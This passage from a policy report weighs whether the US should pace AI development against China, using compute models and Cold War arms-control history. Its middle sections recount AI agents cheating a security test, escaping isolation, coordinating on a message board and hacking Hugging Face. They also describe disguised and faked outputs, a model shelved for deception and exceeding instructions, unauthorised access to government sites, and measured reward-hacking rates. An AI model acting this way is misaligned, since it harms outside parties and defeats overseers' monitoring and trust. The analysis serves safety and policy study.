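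Whether it would do so depends on compute. Suppose an American lab at full speed is a year away from a dangerous level of software, and a Chinese project needs eight months to reach the American lab's current level. If λ is 0.5, reducing the share from 64% to 15% slows the American lab to a little less than half its speed. The table shows how many months each side needs to reach the dangerous level.

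| American lab's compute relative to the Chinese project's | American lab at full speed | American lab with the cap | Chinese project without a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 12 | 25 | 30 |
| 2.25 times | 12 | 25 | 26 |
| Equal | 12 | 25 | 20 |

With 3.5 times the compute, the American lab still reaches the same point more than five months before China. These results don't depend on r, because both sides have to make the same amount of progress.

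Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute in one national project while American companies continue to compete with each other. If four American companies split nine units of compute equally and China put its one unit into a single project, each American company would have 2.25 times as much compute as the Chinese project. The paced lab would be only about a month ahead, which is too small a lead to rely on. In this example, the United States could safely accept the cap only if its leading lab had at least twice the compute of its strongest Chinese rival.

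Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls alone will largely fail to slow down Chinese AI, partly because smuggling and weak enforcement undermine them. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives a more confident forecast for the next few years. It expects the critical period for an intelligence explosion to be 2027 and 2028, when Chinese chips will still be expensive and behind the best ones. It says China could make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement is mediocre, and that strong enforcement could delay this until the late 2030s. If the critical period came in the 2030s instead, China would be in a strong position.

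Pacing for a year or two therefore looks like an acceptable risk if the American compute advantage is as large as these estimates suggest and China can't take the results. It looks much riskier as a permanent policy for one country, which Larsen and Dean don't propose. They think a year's delay would probably be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use that year to set up a more durable arrangement.

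### Copying, theft and open weights

A follower doesn't have to repeat all of the leader's research. It can read published papers, hire the leader's staff, or train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation). Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that most advances in either country quickly spread to the other or get stolen, so differences in training methods have had little effect on the race.

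If China copied every American advance after eight months, it would stay eight months behind at any American speed, so the United States would gain very little by racing and lose very little by pacing moderately. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) make the point about pacing in *How to pace the US frontier*. They argue that it would also slow China down, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. If the United States slowed down enough, though, Chinese companies would run out of advances to copy and would have to do their own research with whatever compute they had.

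Theft could close the gap much more suddenly. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal a model's weights or the methods behind it. Harjas (2026), in *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, notes that cybersecurity startups have broken into AI companies within hours, including one that took over two OpenAI employees' accounts in July 2026. A government's hackers could presumably do better. Harjas worries most about theft of an automated researcher, because the thief could put it to work at once.

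In the example with the 15% cap, suppose China steals all of the American lab's software on the first day. China loses its eight-month lag and reaches the dangerous level after about 22 months, while the paced American lab still needs 25, even with 3.5 times the compute. Raising the cap to a little over 18% would let both reach that level at the same time. At full speed, the American lab would still need only 12 months, because China would not have stolen its chips. Security therefore matters more to a state that is pacing itself than to one that isn't, which supports Parrack's view that the United States should use the time it gains to protect its labs.

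Harjas concludes that the United States shouldn't let its companies push the frontier until they are secure against other governments. That is a good reason not to race to build an automated researcher that China could immediately steal. It would be less persuasive if China were close to building one itself, because waiting would then give up the lead the security was meant to protect.

Open weights, which anyone can download, spread a finished model even faster than theft. They matter less between the United States and China as long as the leading companies keep their best models secret. But they would let other countries catch up quickly by starting from a recent model, so a limit that covered only the United States and China might not last long.

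Copying could also make a limit easier to accept, because a state has less to gain from breaking it if it expects its rival to catch up within months. But a follower that can steal the leader's work has less need for an agreement that gives it access to that work in exchange for restraint.

### From better models to a decisive advantage

To gain a decisive strategic advantage, a state would have to turn its better models into better weapons, deploy those weapons, and defeat its rival before the rival could respond. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) calls the argument behind Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks how a marginally better model would lead to military domination and why manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics would stop mattering.

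The software ratios in the growth example don't show that the leader could impose its will on a rival. With a software advantage of 3.07 times, the leader can do the same work with about a third of the chips. That would be very useful, but the United States already has seven to nine times China's compute and can't impose its will on China. The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 didn't give the United States that power over the Soviet Union either. If AI workers are roughly as good on both sides, it is hard to see why having three times as many would give the leader that power when a much larger advantage in chips has not.

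Parrack thinks the number of AI workers would matter more once AI systems do a large share of economic and military work. With nine times as many, the United States could put several defenders against every Chinese attacker and still have more left over for other jobs. But the defence could still fail, since an attacker may need to find only one weakness. Astral Codex Ten expects China to be strongest at applying AI, because it already outperforms the United States in most advanced manufacturing and in building infrastructure. A state with models six months behind might not be behind militarily if it were a year faster at putting them into factories and drones.

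A lead in quality might be more dangerous than a lead in numbers. If research became fast enough, six months could separate a system that only helps with cyberattacks from one that can disable a rival's defences by itself. Software can also spread much faster than tanks or aircraft. But the leader would have to be sure that its attack would work against secret systems it had never tested, and that it would stop nuclear retaliation, since one surviving submarine could make the victory disastrous. Nobody has shown how a superintelligence would solve these problems, though a government might reasonably think that it could.

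If a decisive advantage is less likely than Brose believes, then W, the value of winning in the two-state model, is smaller, and governments are less tempted to break an agreement. But if officials in Washington or Beijing are convinced, even without proof, that the first automated lab will bring a decisive advantage, they will behave as though W were very large.

Bauschard also makes Katzke and Futerman's point that a state might not be able to control an AI powerful enough to give it such an advantage.

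## Whether the leading side would keep control of its systems

A state has reason to fear automating AI research first only if it might lose control of the resulting systems. In 2026, OpenAI failed to notice for more than a week that hundreds of its agents were attacking another company, and other developers had incidents too. These cases show that leading companies sometimes can't contain their models. They are weaker evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, or of whether a state that automated carefully and alone would still face one.

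### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. In a test called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents shared discoveries on an improvised message board and then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Most of this activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

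METR investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between July 7 and 13, and that 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found a general way to cheat on ExploitGym within four hours. They then spent days trying to disguise the cheating, because they believed the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained that way. Most of the attackers hoped to learn how the scorer worked. Their belief about the scorer was wrong, so the attack did not raise their scores.

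The agents' behaviour seems to have been aimed at passing a test, with little sign of power-seeking. Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and some refused to take part on ethical grounds. But agents deliberately faked output in more than 7% of the transcripts. The fakes were easy to spot and meant for the scorer, but the agents were practising a skill that would also work against a human reader.

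The damage was modest. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. This access matters more for automated research because the agents doing it would work on such clusters every day. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data or its products.

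OpenAI stopped the agents once it understood what they were doing, so this was not a full loss of control, but it was slow to understand. An internal team had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realise what that meant. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in.

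OpenAI then quarantined the research model, paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release, and held back its largest training run for longer. Early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking also contributed to the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stricter isolation and a monitoring system that alerts staff, who should stop the work if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

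OpenAI concluded that its current monitoring would have caught the agents more than a day before they broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT cut such attempts by up to a factor of 100. If these findings are right, OpenAI could have prevented the accident with tools it largely already had. METR and Redwood could not confirm them, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their review. They took no payment, but they relied on about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI.

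### A second pause and a shelved model

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. A few days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) called Astra the company's most aligned model to date. OpenAI had turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into a trap to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, the older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

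That is a large improvement, but OpenAI built the test around a failure it had just been working to remove. A score of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. A model that attacked in 1% of cases would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without an attack.

About a month after the restart, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* reports that the company had disclosed further cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. The report mentions no damage to the websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

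On September 28, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back with them. *More Deceptive Than Predecessor* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that it did worse than its predecessor at staying within its authority and reporting its own actions. No outside harm followed, since the public never got the model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

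The shelved model is in some ways more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was by then trying very hard to improve its models' behaviour and the next version still behaved worse. If AI systems both built and checked each generation, a regression like this might pass into later generations before anyone noticed. In this case people did notice, and the company gave up the release. A developer that keeps catching such regressions and holding back the affected models could automate a good deal of research without losing control.

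### How often models cheat in tests

Several groups have measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five frontier models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute gave them cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

In December 2026, the AI security startup Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats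 its purpose. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and lists open models from the American company Nvidia and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst.

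The results depend heavily on how testers set up the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under those instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. Earlier audits of similar tests found cheating in only 0.3% and 3.4% of records, though they counted cheating differently.

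### Why a cheating rate is not a probability of catastrophe

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about higher-stakes settings. Some evidence supports this. The attack on Hugging Face began as cheating on a test, and InternetUA cites an August 2026 Anthropic study in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

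But whether cheating leads to catastrophe also depends on what the model can do, what it has access to, and whether anyone stops it. Suppose a company gives a million tasks to a model that cheats in 0.8% of them, or 8,000 times. If one cheat in ten million grows into a disaster, the chance of a disaster is 0.08%. If one in 10,000 does, the chance is 55%. A model that cheats in 62.8% of tasks would have only a 6% chance of causing a disaster if one cheat in ten million escalated. Nobody has measured the rate of escalation, and it probably rises as models become more capable.

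This calculation also assumes that each cheat is independent of the others. At Hugging Face, one agent's discovery quickly became available to hundreds of others, so the failures happened together. And Gray Swan chose its scenarios to reveal cheating, so they are not a random sample of the work an automated lab would do.

Expert surveys ask about catastrophe directly, but they have problems too. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One group's median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group's median estimate was a 10% chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. The second event is a special case of the first,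 so it can't be more likely, but mentioning a cause apparently made the outcome easier to imagine.

With the two-state model's original payoffs, a state benefits from automating alone if q1, the risk when one state automates, is below 9%. One of the two medians is below that level and the other is above it. Neither median is a close match for q1, because the survey questions covered all future AI with no time limit and were not about one state automating before another. The survey also came well before the events of 2026.

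Newer warnings come mostly from individuals. Martin's *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* mentions Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher who warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and repeated the claim. They know these systems far better than most of the people in the survey. But people who speak up are probably more worried than their colleagues, so their warnings are weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

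### Whether one racer is enough to create the danger

A state has a selfish reason to keep an agreement if q1 is high, but not if only q2 (the risk when both states automate) is high.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) draws on a two-day workshop with 20 experts and has authors at both Western and Chinese institutions. It describes how AI agents with goals of their own could falsify safety experiments, insert dangerous goals into the training data of later models, or use a company's chips for research that nobody ordered. Fifteen months after the paper came out, OpenAI's agents did something close to the last of these. All three could happen to a developer with no rivals, so they belong to q1.

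Other dangers in the paper grow with competition. Companies may hand most of their research to AI because their competitors do, and safety measures may fall behind as capabilities improve. More developers at the frontier would give thieves more places to steal from and cautious developers more people to coordinate with. These dangers raise q2. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain whether AI systems will improve themselves rapidly, and they call their accounts of how it might happen speculative.

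The causes of the Hugging Face incident were also mixed. OpenAI's training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and its agents rarely gave up on tasks they couldn't solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. A company without competitors could easily have made the same mistakes. Haste may better explain why OpenAI missed the warning in May and ran the tests without its usual monitoring, although OpenAI doesn't say so. Every frontier developer is already racing, so there is no record of how one would behave without that pressure.

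Competition would make it harder for labs to accept the delays that safeguards cause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. If monitoring covered all of a lab's research, and λ in the growth equation were 0.5, the lab would work about 9% more slowly and lose around a month a year. The United States could accept that delay with its present lead over China, but a company whose American rivals are only weeks behind might be more reluctant.

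Automation therefore probably creates some danger by itself, and racing adds to it. This gives only limited support to the case for an easy agreement, because cheap safeguards could lower q1 enough to make automating alone attractive again. The accidents so far have also harmed outsiders more than the leader. Hugging Face lost data and credentials, while OpenAI lost some weeks of work. A government could conclude that going first leads to accidents that mainly harm others, and this would hardly deter it unless it believed that automated research could lead to something much worse.

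### How incidents change what rivals believe

The Hugging Face incident created shared fear among the companies. Martin writes that it alarmed the industry's smartest people, and that within a day of Amodei's September essay, leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with its call to slow down. The companies were much slower to make commitments than public statements, and Martin thinks they still see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma.

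After the same incident, a developer can also come to believe that it has fixed the problem. OpenAI restarted in August partly because of its new safeguards and Astra's perfect score, but had to stop again within about a month. A government running its own programme would be tempted to believe the same after every repair, and unlike a company, it might keep the next failure secret.

A rival may instead blame the company and leave its own plans unchanged. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. By then there was good reason to think the problem wasn't limited to one company. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped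 from test environments to cheat, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Amodei called for pacing about a month later.

How a government interprets an incident can determine whether it prefers to keep an agreement. Suppose it thinks there is a 20% chance that automated research is very dangerous, with a q1 of 20%, and an 80% chance that it is fairly safe, with a q1 of 5%. Its average estimate of q1 is 8%, just low enough for it to automate alone. Then an incident happens that would be twice as likely if the research were very dangerous. The government's estimate rises to 10%, and it prefers to keep an agreement. If it instead thinks the incident only shows that one company was careless, its estimate stays at 8%. Even if the estimate does rise, a year without incidents could undo the change. If such a year is half as likely when the research is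 very dangerous, the estimate falls back to 8%.

Rivals probably find it easier to blame each other when they are in different countries. An American official could cite the high cheating rates of some Chinese open models as evidence that American labs are the safe ones, even though two American models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had higher rates. A Chinese official could point out that the best-documented failure happened at an American company. Each would then mainly fear the other country's AI, and in the two-state model that fear makes a state hurry.

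Publishing the evidence makes it harder to dismiss. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 37-page account from OpenAI and a 91-page analysis from METR and Redwood, both of which Chinese officials can read. But the incident showed that AI agents can break into real companies without human direction, and OpenAI now says Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. A military planner might find that more attractive than frightening. If the incident doubles the value a government puts on winning, from 10 to 20, the q1 needed to deter it rises from 9% to 17%, so the government could be more afraid than before and still want to automate first.

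## Past attempts to limit a technology before a rival had it

During the Cold War, American and Soviet leaders often feared a weapon and still wanted to have it first. Between 1946 and 1972 they considered at least six limits on weapons or weapons tests. Three never took effect, the Soviet Union secretly broke a fourth, and two lasted for decades.

### The offer to give up the atomic bomb

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up on certain conditions. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. The first full plan came in March from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, a public administrator. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the bomb's design, headed its technical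 advisers. The advisers thought inspections alone could not prevent cheating, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread these plants among several countries so that, if the arrangement collapsed, no country would have all of them and each would have less to fear from another rushing to build a bomb.

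Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, made it much harder for the Soviet Union to accept. He wanted violations punished swiftly, possibly by atomic attack, with no country able to veto the punishment. The Soviet Union would have to open its uranium resources to a survey at the start, but the United States would not hand over its bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned what the Soviet Union had and then walked away. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union would have to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

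The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed that disarmament come first, the reverse of Baruch's plan. All countries would destroy their atomic bombs within three months, although only the United States had any, and each country would punish violations under its own laws. In December the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

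Each government had reasons to refuse the other's terms. American forces were shrinking after the war, and many officials thought they needed the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Soviet leaders expected the United Nations to side with Washington and worried that inspectors would find targets for an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without threatening the Soviet Union. Coe and Vaynman's theory describes this same conflict.

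Better diplomacy probably wouldn't have saved the plan. By the middle of 1946, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin was already building a bomb and apparently feared neither its effects nor an arms race, and many American officials were sure they could stay ahead. In the two-state model, one confident government is enough to prevent a limit, and in 1946 both were confident. Remarkably, influential Americans still seriously considered giving up their country's monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute this to the shock of the bomb, the terrible war that had just ended, and scientists who campaigned for international control.

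### What four years of monopoly were worth

The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted from July 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949. It is the nearest thing to a historical test of whether a lead in one technology lets a state dominate its rival, and the United States gained much less than dominance. Secretary of State James Byrnes took up international control of atomic energy in late 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help in negotiations with Moscow. In 1948, still without a bomb of its own, the Soviet Union backed a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

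Several American generals, and for a time the philosopher Bertrand Russell, wanted the United States to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had an atomic bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not attack. It had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it did not know where many of its targets were. The Soviet army could have occupied much of Europe in response. The American public was tired of war, and officials saw little urgency because they expected the American monopoly to last. Planners assumed in one war plan that it would probably last until 1956, and many officials even opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

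The United States could have avoided its overconfidence about its nuclear lead. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of its wartime science, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. General Leslie Groves, who led the wartime bomb project, thought Soviet industry was far too backward for that and compared it to an oxcart. Spying helped the Soviet Union catch up, as did an official American account of the project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. A government that relies on an optimistic estimate of its lead in AI could make the same mistake.

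The US monopoly on atomic bombs is weaker evidence about automated AI research, because automated researchers could work on their own successors and atomic bombs could not. The United States also needed more than two years to accumulate 13 bombs, and its stockpile passed 100 only in 1949, so the monopoly ended just as it was becoming more useful. On the other hand, the United States had four years to exploit its atomic lead, whereas most estimates of its AI lead over China are under a year.

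### A pledge that nobody offered to Moscow

After the Soviet test, American officials considered building a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The General Advisory Committee (1949), a group of scientists under Oppenheimer who advised the US Atomic Energy Commission, opposed an all-out effort. Six members wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, arguing that building it would not deter the Soviet Union from doing the same. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the bomb.

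Fermi and Rabi thought the pledge could work even without inspectors. The committee believed that nobody could be sure a design worked without exploding it, and Fermi and Rabi considered it highly probable that American instruments would detect a foreign test. A country that cheated would therefore risk discovery before it had a reliable weapon. It would also gain little from having one, because the United States could still retaliate with its atomic bombs.

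Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950 without making the offer. In 1952 a State Department panel tried again, hoping to head off the first American test, due that autumn, and negotiate a ban on all such tests while neither side had the weapon. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) lists Oppenheimer, Bush and Allen Dulles of the CIA among the panel's members. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) reports that the panel found no support in Washington. Truman wanted to delay the test briefly to keep it out of the presidential election, but that failed too, because advisers thought even a short postponement too wasteful.

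The United States exploded its first hydrogen device in November 1952 and a bomb that a plane could carry in March 1954. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The American lead lasted about three years, or 20 months counting from the March 1954 test.

Herbert York, the first director of the American weapons laboratory at Livermore, later argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that holding back would almost certainly not have led to disaster. He thought it would probably also have delayed the Soviet Union, which would not have had an American explosion as evidence that a better design was possible. Researchers writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) argue that fallout from the American test may also have shown Soviet scientists part of the design, namely that the fuel had to be strongly compressed.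 British scientists learned this from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

It is much less certain whether the Soviet Union would have accepted a pledge. McGeorge Bundy, the panel's former secretary, wrote in The New York Review of Books that there was no sign that the Soviets hesitated to build the bomb. But if York was right, the United States could have waited without relying on Soviet goodwill. The same argument supports pacing AI when the leader has a large advantage in compute, although a rival's progress in AI would be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

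### More warheads on each missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, can send several nuclear warheads to different targets. The United States started testing MIRVs in 1968, several years ahead of the Soviet Union. MIRVs made a surprise attack more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and needs two warheads to destroy one enemy missile in its silo. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker would use all its missiles to destroy 500 of its rival's. With eight warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 with 250 missiles and keep 750.

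In 1969 Gerard Smith, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union stop where they were in the arms race and give up missile defences and MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile that can hit separate targets). A ban on MIRVs was easier to verify before a country finished testing them, because satellites and radar could observe test flights, but only an inspector could check how many warheads each finished missile carried. By June 1969 the United States had flown seven tests of its MIRVed Minuteman missile and had scheduled 21 more over the next year. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016) describes how President Nixon prevented Smith from making the proposal to the Soviet Union.

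In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), each side eventually proposed terms that suited it for a ban on MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads. The United States offered to ban testing and deployment, which would have stopped the Soviet Union from developing a working MIRV. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment, which would have let it catch up in testing. Washington demanded inspections, and Moscow rejected them.

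*Special SALT BriefNotes*, a set of American briefing notes from May 1972, blames the Soviet terms for the failure. Kieninger argues that Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, insisted on inspections so that Moscow would refuse. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) supports this argument. It reports that an official advisory committee had told Nixon that a ban on test flights needed no inspectors, and says that hard-liners in both capitals wanted to avoid a ban.

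The SALT I agreement of 1972 capped missile launchers but did not limit MIRVs, which let one missile carry several independently targeted warheads. Kissinger assured senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet Union began deploying them in 1974, and some of its missiles were large enough to carry more warheads than American ones. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Kissinger told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world". *Reflections The SALT Process* quotes a supporter of the later SALT II treaty who said that each side had added about 3,000 warheads since 1972.

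The United States had serious reasons for refusing to ban MIRVs. The Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year, Congress was reluctant to pay for more American ones, and MIRVs were a cheap response. William Hyland, a close associate of Kissinger, thought the refusal had harmed American security, but doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have persuaded both the Pentagon and Moscow to accept a ban. Still, the American lead lasted only a few years, after which both countries' land-based missiles were more vulnerable.

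Smith warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons unrestricted would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". A limit on AI could have the same effect. If it covered only pretraining, for example, companies could put more of their compute into reinforcement learning.

### A treaty the Soviet Union broke in secret

Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty. The programme was advanced, but a state with nuclear weapons had little need for germ weapons, and the United States did not want poorer countries to acquire them. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development and production of such weapons. It provided for no routine inspections, and a country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

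The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own programme. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the researcher Milton Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, some of them in a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Western governments did not know how large the programme was until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Pasechnik revealed a programme ten times as large as American or British intelligence had estimated.

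The Soviet motive is still unclear. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that even a detailed history of the programme could not establish its purpose or intended targets. Moscow might have believed that the United States was cheating too. American agencies had spread disinformation that could have encouraged this belief, but Leitenberg concluded after interviewing former Soviet officials that the disinformation had not influenced the decision.

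Cheating was easy to hide because the same laboratories can make vaccines and weapons. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, this still makes it hard to judge whether Russia complies. Data centres present a similar problem, but failing to detect a secret AI programme could do much more harm. The Soviet Union could not have used germ weapons against the United States without risking nuclear retaliation, so its breach did not bring it dominance.

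### Two limits that lasted

In March 1954, a test of the first hydrogen bomb that the United States could carry in a plane spread fallout over a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. President Eisenhower considered a moratorium on testing, partly because protests were damaging America's reputation. Galison and Bernstein report that he gave up the idea when the military and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission opposed it. An informal moratorium began in 1958. The Soviet Union ended it in 1961 with a long series of tests that it had prepared in secret, including the largest nuclear explosion in history.

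Negotiators then failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States demanded about seven inspections a year, while the Soviet Union offered no more than three. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the two countries close to war, they and Britain settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground.

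The treaty covered roughly the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. In 1961, *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* estimated that the United States had a 60% to 90% chance of detecting an explosion less than 3% as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb if it took place underwater near the Soviet Union or China. Neither side gave up much, because both already had hydrogen bombs and could keep improving them through underground tests. They carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. The treaty greatly reduced fallout and is still in force, but it did not stop the two sides from competing to design better weapons.

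The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is closer to a limit on a first-mover advantage. A country with a defence against nuclear retaliation could threaten to attack with little fear of the response. Kissinger warned senators of the danger of "creating a defense to blunt the other side's retaliatory capability". The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each, far too few to protect a whole country from a large attack. In 1974 the two countries reduced the limit to one site each.

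The Soviet Union already had a small missile defence system around Moscow, and the United States was building a more advanced one. But nobody was close to building a defence that could stop a large attack, and an attacker could overwhelm any planned system with more warheads. The American system survived in the Senate in 1969 only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972) told American officials that the United States gave up nothing under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and gained time to develop better defences for missile sites. The United States closed its only site in 1976, a few months after completing it.

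The United States and the Soviet Union could check compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by satellite, because a nationwide missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found a radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew openly to build new missile defences.

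### Why these two lasted

Fear, equality between the rivals, easy detection and low military value could each explain why some limits lasted. The table compares the cases on these four factors. Some entries are judgements that historians could dispute.

| Limit | Shared fear | Who led | Could outsiders see cheating? | Value of what states would give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | Strong in America, apparently weak in Stalin | United States, by far | Tests, but not factories | Very high | No agreement |
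| Hydrogen bomb tests, 1949–52 | Strong among American scientists | United States | Yes | High | No offer |
| MIRVs, 1969–72 | Some on both sides | United States | Yes, until testing ended | High | No limit |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | Moderate | United States, until it stopped | Hardly at all | Low for the United States | Broken in secret |
| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | Strong | United States, but both had hydrogen bombs | Yes | Low | Still in force |
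| Missile defences, 1972 | Strong | United States, slightly | Yes | Doubtful | Lasted 30 years |

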